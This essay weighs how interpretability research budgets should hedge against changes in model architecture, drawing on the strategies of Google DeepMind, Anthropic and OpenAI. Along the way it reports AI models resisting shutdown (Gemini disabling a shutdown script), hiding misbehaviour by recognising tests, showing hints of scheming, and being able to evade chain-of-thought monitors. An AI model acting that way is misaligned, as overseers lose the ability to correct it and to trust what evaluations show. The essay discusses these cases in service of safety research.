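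AI agents could change the calculation more than anything else in this list, because they make studies cheaper to repeat. Suppose the map is worth $V$, the architecture has a 50% chance of changing, and redoing the map on a new architecture would recover 90% of its worth. If redoing it costs $0.5V$, the project's expected value is $0.95V - 0.25V = 0.7V$. If agents reduce that cost to $0.05V$, the expected value is about $0.93V$, and the dataset has almost no advantage over the map.

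Agents already do some of this work. Google DeepMind's list of the field's successes includes investigations systematic enough for agents to run. But the tools may not help the agents much. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which current methods for reading activations gave interpretability agents no clear gain over ordinary behavioural tests. Someone also has to check the agents' findings. Outsiders still lack the weights of closed models, so easier replication helps developers more than it helps independent groups.

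### What Google DeepMind's team decided

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for a nearly complete account of how a network computes. During 2025 it turned instead to problems that stand in the way of AGI going well, and began to judge its methods by whether they succeed on concrete tasks. The team was disappointed with progress towards the earlier goal, including its own. Most existing techniques struggled with large models, long chains of thought and agents. Newer models had also become more interesting to study because they show hints of scheming and of recognising when they are being tested. These reasons for the change would apply equally if every model were still a standard transformer.

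The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It especially values work that would be useful within two to five years, because it thinks AGI could arrive that soon. Over ten years, under the table's assumptions, the map would have to be more than three times as valuable as the dataset, so a group with that horizon has reason to consider architecture.

An appendix to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* responds to the objection that AGI might be fundamentally different from current models. The team expects that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will look roughly like current language models. If the paradigm shifts later, the team considers trying hard to understand the current frontier "a fairly robust strategy" that will adapt. The team concedes that someone who expects a very different AGI might reasonably prefer basic research on deep learning, but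 it is hard to tell in advance what will transfer, and much interpretability work transfers poorly. The team suggests prioritizing topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

The team's preference for simple methods may protect it more than its choice of topics does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had put far more effort into, did no better. Remaking a vector from two prompts takes almost no work, so it hardly matters whether the old one works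 on the next model.

Simple methods can still depend on the architecture. Researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. They read its chain of thought, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and tested the guess by stating in the prompt that shutdown took precedence. The model then always complied. This method relied on readable reasoning, though not on knowledge of attention heads. Deep looping could make readable reasoning less common.

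### Objections to the change of direction

Some readers disliked the ten-year horizon. One argued that nobody could have predicted how the work of Newton or Darwin would change the world, and that expecting results within ten years steers researchers away from such discoveries. Another defended small improvements, as a commenter had in the exchange with Wentworth. In terms of the formula, the dispute is about whether anyone can estimate $V$ for basic research. If nobody can, a careful estimate of $p$ and $t$ adds little. The team accepts that its critics may be right about where the largest breakthroughs come from, and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it thinks too many already do so, because they enjoy it.

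Superposition may also be a less durable research topic than it looks. Early evidence for it included a neuron in an image network that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread such cases. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret. With later architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of them are. Cammarata concludes that faults in the old design caused much of the apparent mixing of concepts within neurons, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters.

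Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the InceptionV1 result concerns images. If the hypothesis holds more widely, a topic that seemed to be about neural networks in general was partly about one old architecture. It would also mean that $t$ can be greater than 1, because newer designs made it more useful to study neurons directly. A group that abandoned that approach because of InceptionV1 would have done so too early.

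### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Amodei, the company's chief executive, had earlier suggested that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has, instead of discovering each weakness by trial. The team's long-term agenda was to break networks down into interpretable parts and explain how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misalignment that models don't put into words and trace the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

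One reason to invest in methods for reading activations is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newest models, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey links this concern to growing capability and concludes that methods for reading activations have become more urgent. Another reason is that researchers need to investigate the year's incidents.

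On the assumptions in the table, work that produces useful results within 6 to 18 months loses little value to architectural change. Even the map of attention heads would need to be worth only 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as the dataset. Shorter projects therefore reduce the risk, even when a group chooses them for other reasons, but the team may have to redo much of the work for each new model. Anthropic is better placed to do this than most groups because it has the weights and knows the next design before anyone else.

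OpenAI depends more openly on a single method, chain-of-thought monitoring. Tomek Korbak wrote that it "has no good substitute now" and that he was deeply worried about losing it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI also lists safety training, behavioural testing and review of the code that agents write among its layers of defence. These three can run without a chain of thought, so deep looping wouldn't disable them directly, but they provide less evidence about what a model intends.

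OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, though the evidence comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try. It calls preserving monitorability a core research goal and says the results show the importance of auditing techniques that examine more than the chain of thought. A company that pursued both would be hedging in the way the two-monitor example recommends.

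OpenAI's researchers mostly blame growing capability for the decline in monitorability, yet they defended Astra by saying that OpenAI had limited its looping, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026). A developer partly chooses $p$, which an outside group has to forecast. If OpenAI's main way of checking its models is worth $V$ to it and a new design would preserve only a share $t$ of that value, then OpenAI loses $(1-t)V$ by adopting the design, plus whatever it spends on a replacement. A developer that leaves this loss and spending out of its research budget will underestimate the cost of the new design.

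### What else the money could buy

A project can hold its value across architectures and still be a poor use of money. Barez and colleagues list opportunity cost among the risks of interpretability research, warning that systems could be less safe overall if developers invest too much in it and too little in behavioural safeguards or alignment training. The compute required is part of the problem. Training cross-layer transcoders, which replace a model's feed-forward blocks so that researchers can trace its circuits, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. Barez and colleagues consider the method intractable for frontier models at present.

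Some researchers warn against requiring complete understanding of a model before deploying it. They argue that partial understanding with strong behavioural safeguards may be enough for ordinary services, and that waiting would delay both the models' benefits and the experience gained from using them. They recommend dividing investment among interpretability, behavioural evaluation, training, monitoring, the software around models, and technical governance. Before making any large investment in interpretability, they say, investors should estimate how much it would improve safety compared with other uses of the money.

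That comparison covers $V$ and the cost of obtaining it. The survey discusses transfer to other architectures separately, as an open problem, but it belongs in the same comparison. Suppose a circuit study and a set of behavioural tests would reduce risk equally per dollar on today's models. With the illustrative values of $t$, even odds of an architecture change would make the tests a much better investment. The circuit study could still be the better investment if it can show something the tests can't, such as whether a model that passes every test is deceptive. Barez and colleagues expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable for diagnosing such failures in the near term.

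### Three ways to spend a research budget

Concentrating on current models works well if the research is useful within a year or two, if AI systems soon take over much of the research, or if developers change the architecture slowly. It is also the easiest strategy to check, because researchers can test their methods on models that people use. But by late 2026, studying the current frontier no longer means studying the standard transformer. A group that studies Llama 3 because it has good tools is relying on its results carrying over to designs that developers have already adopted. Google DeepMind's argument for studying the frontier doesn't support this choice, because its strategy adapts only if researchers switch models as the frontier changes.

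A group could instead favour general methods, such as data filtering, behavioural evaluations, or probes that take little compute to retrain. These protect it against architectural changes without requiring it to forecast which design will become standard. However, the group may choose projects for their high $t$ and overlook their low $V$. A method may apply to every architecture because it uses so little information about any of them, as behavioural tests do. The dispute about superposition also suggests that researchers are not very good at recognising in advance what will generalise.

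The remaining option is to pay for early tests on new designs, in order to measure $t$ before committing to larger projects. Suppose that under the present architecture the map is worth 1.3 and the dataset 1, that $p = 0.5$, and that the map's $t$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9. The map is then worth either 0.78 or 1.24, or 1.01 on average, while the dataset is worth 0.95. Without a test, the group would choose the map. A test that revealed $t$ would allow it to switch to the dataset when the map transfers badly, which raises the average to

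$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.24) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.95) \approx 1.09$$

If results are proportional to the money left for the main project, the test is worth up to about 8% of the group's budget, or most of one person's time in a team of ten. At $p = 0.9$ it is worth up to 13%. At $p = 0.1$ it is worth nothing, because the map is the better choice whatever the test shows.

An early test can also be wasted because most proposed architectures never reach a frontier model. If the design being tested has a one-in-four chance of becoming the main frontier architecture, the same test is worth only about 2% of the budget. This favours testing designs that large models already use, such as hybrids with mixture-of-experts layers, over designs that exist only in papers. A test can also mislead if the model is too small. Google DeepMind's team holds projects on tiny language models to a higher standard because their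 findings may be quirks that don't generalise. Much of the evidence on Mamba comes from tiny models.

One argument for early tests is that a single result can inform many groups. If twenty groups face the same choice between a map and a dataset, the test could be worth twenty times as much to the field as to the group that runs it, so without outside support the groups will run too few. A funder could pay for the test and require publication. Discoveries also tend to be easier in new settings. Google DeepMind's team encourages researchers to be the first to investigate a new kind of model properly, and in 2025 it thought work on reasoning models could have far more impact than further work on sparse autoencoders.

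Developers could run these tests first, and Redwood Research has proposed that they share this kind of evidence about monitorability. Outside groups have to wait for public weights. So far, these are available for large hybrid and mixture-of-experts models, but only for small looped models.
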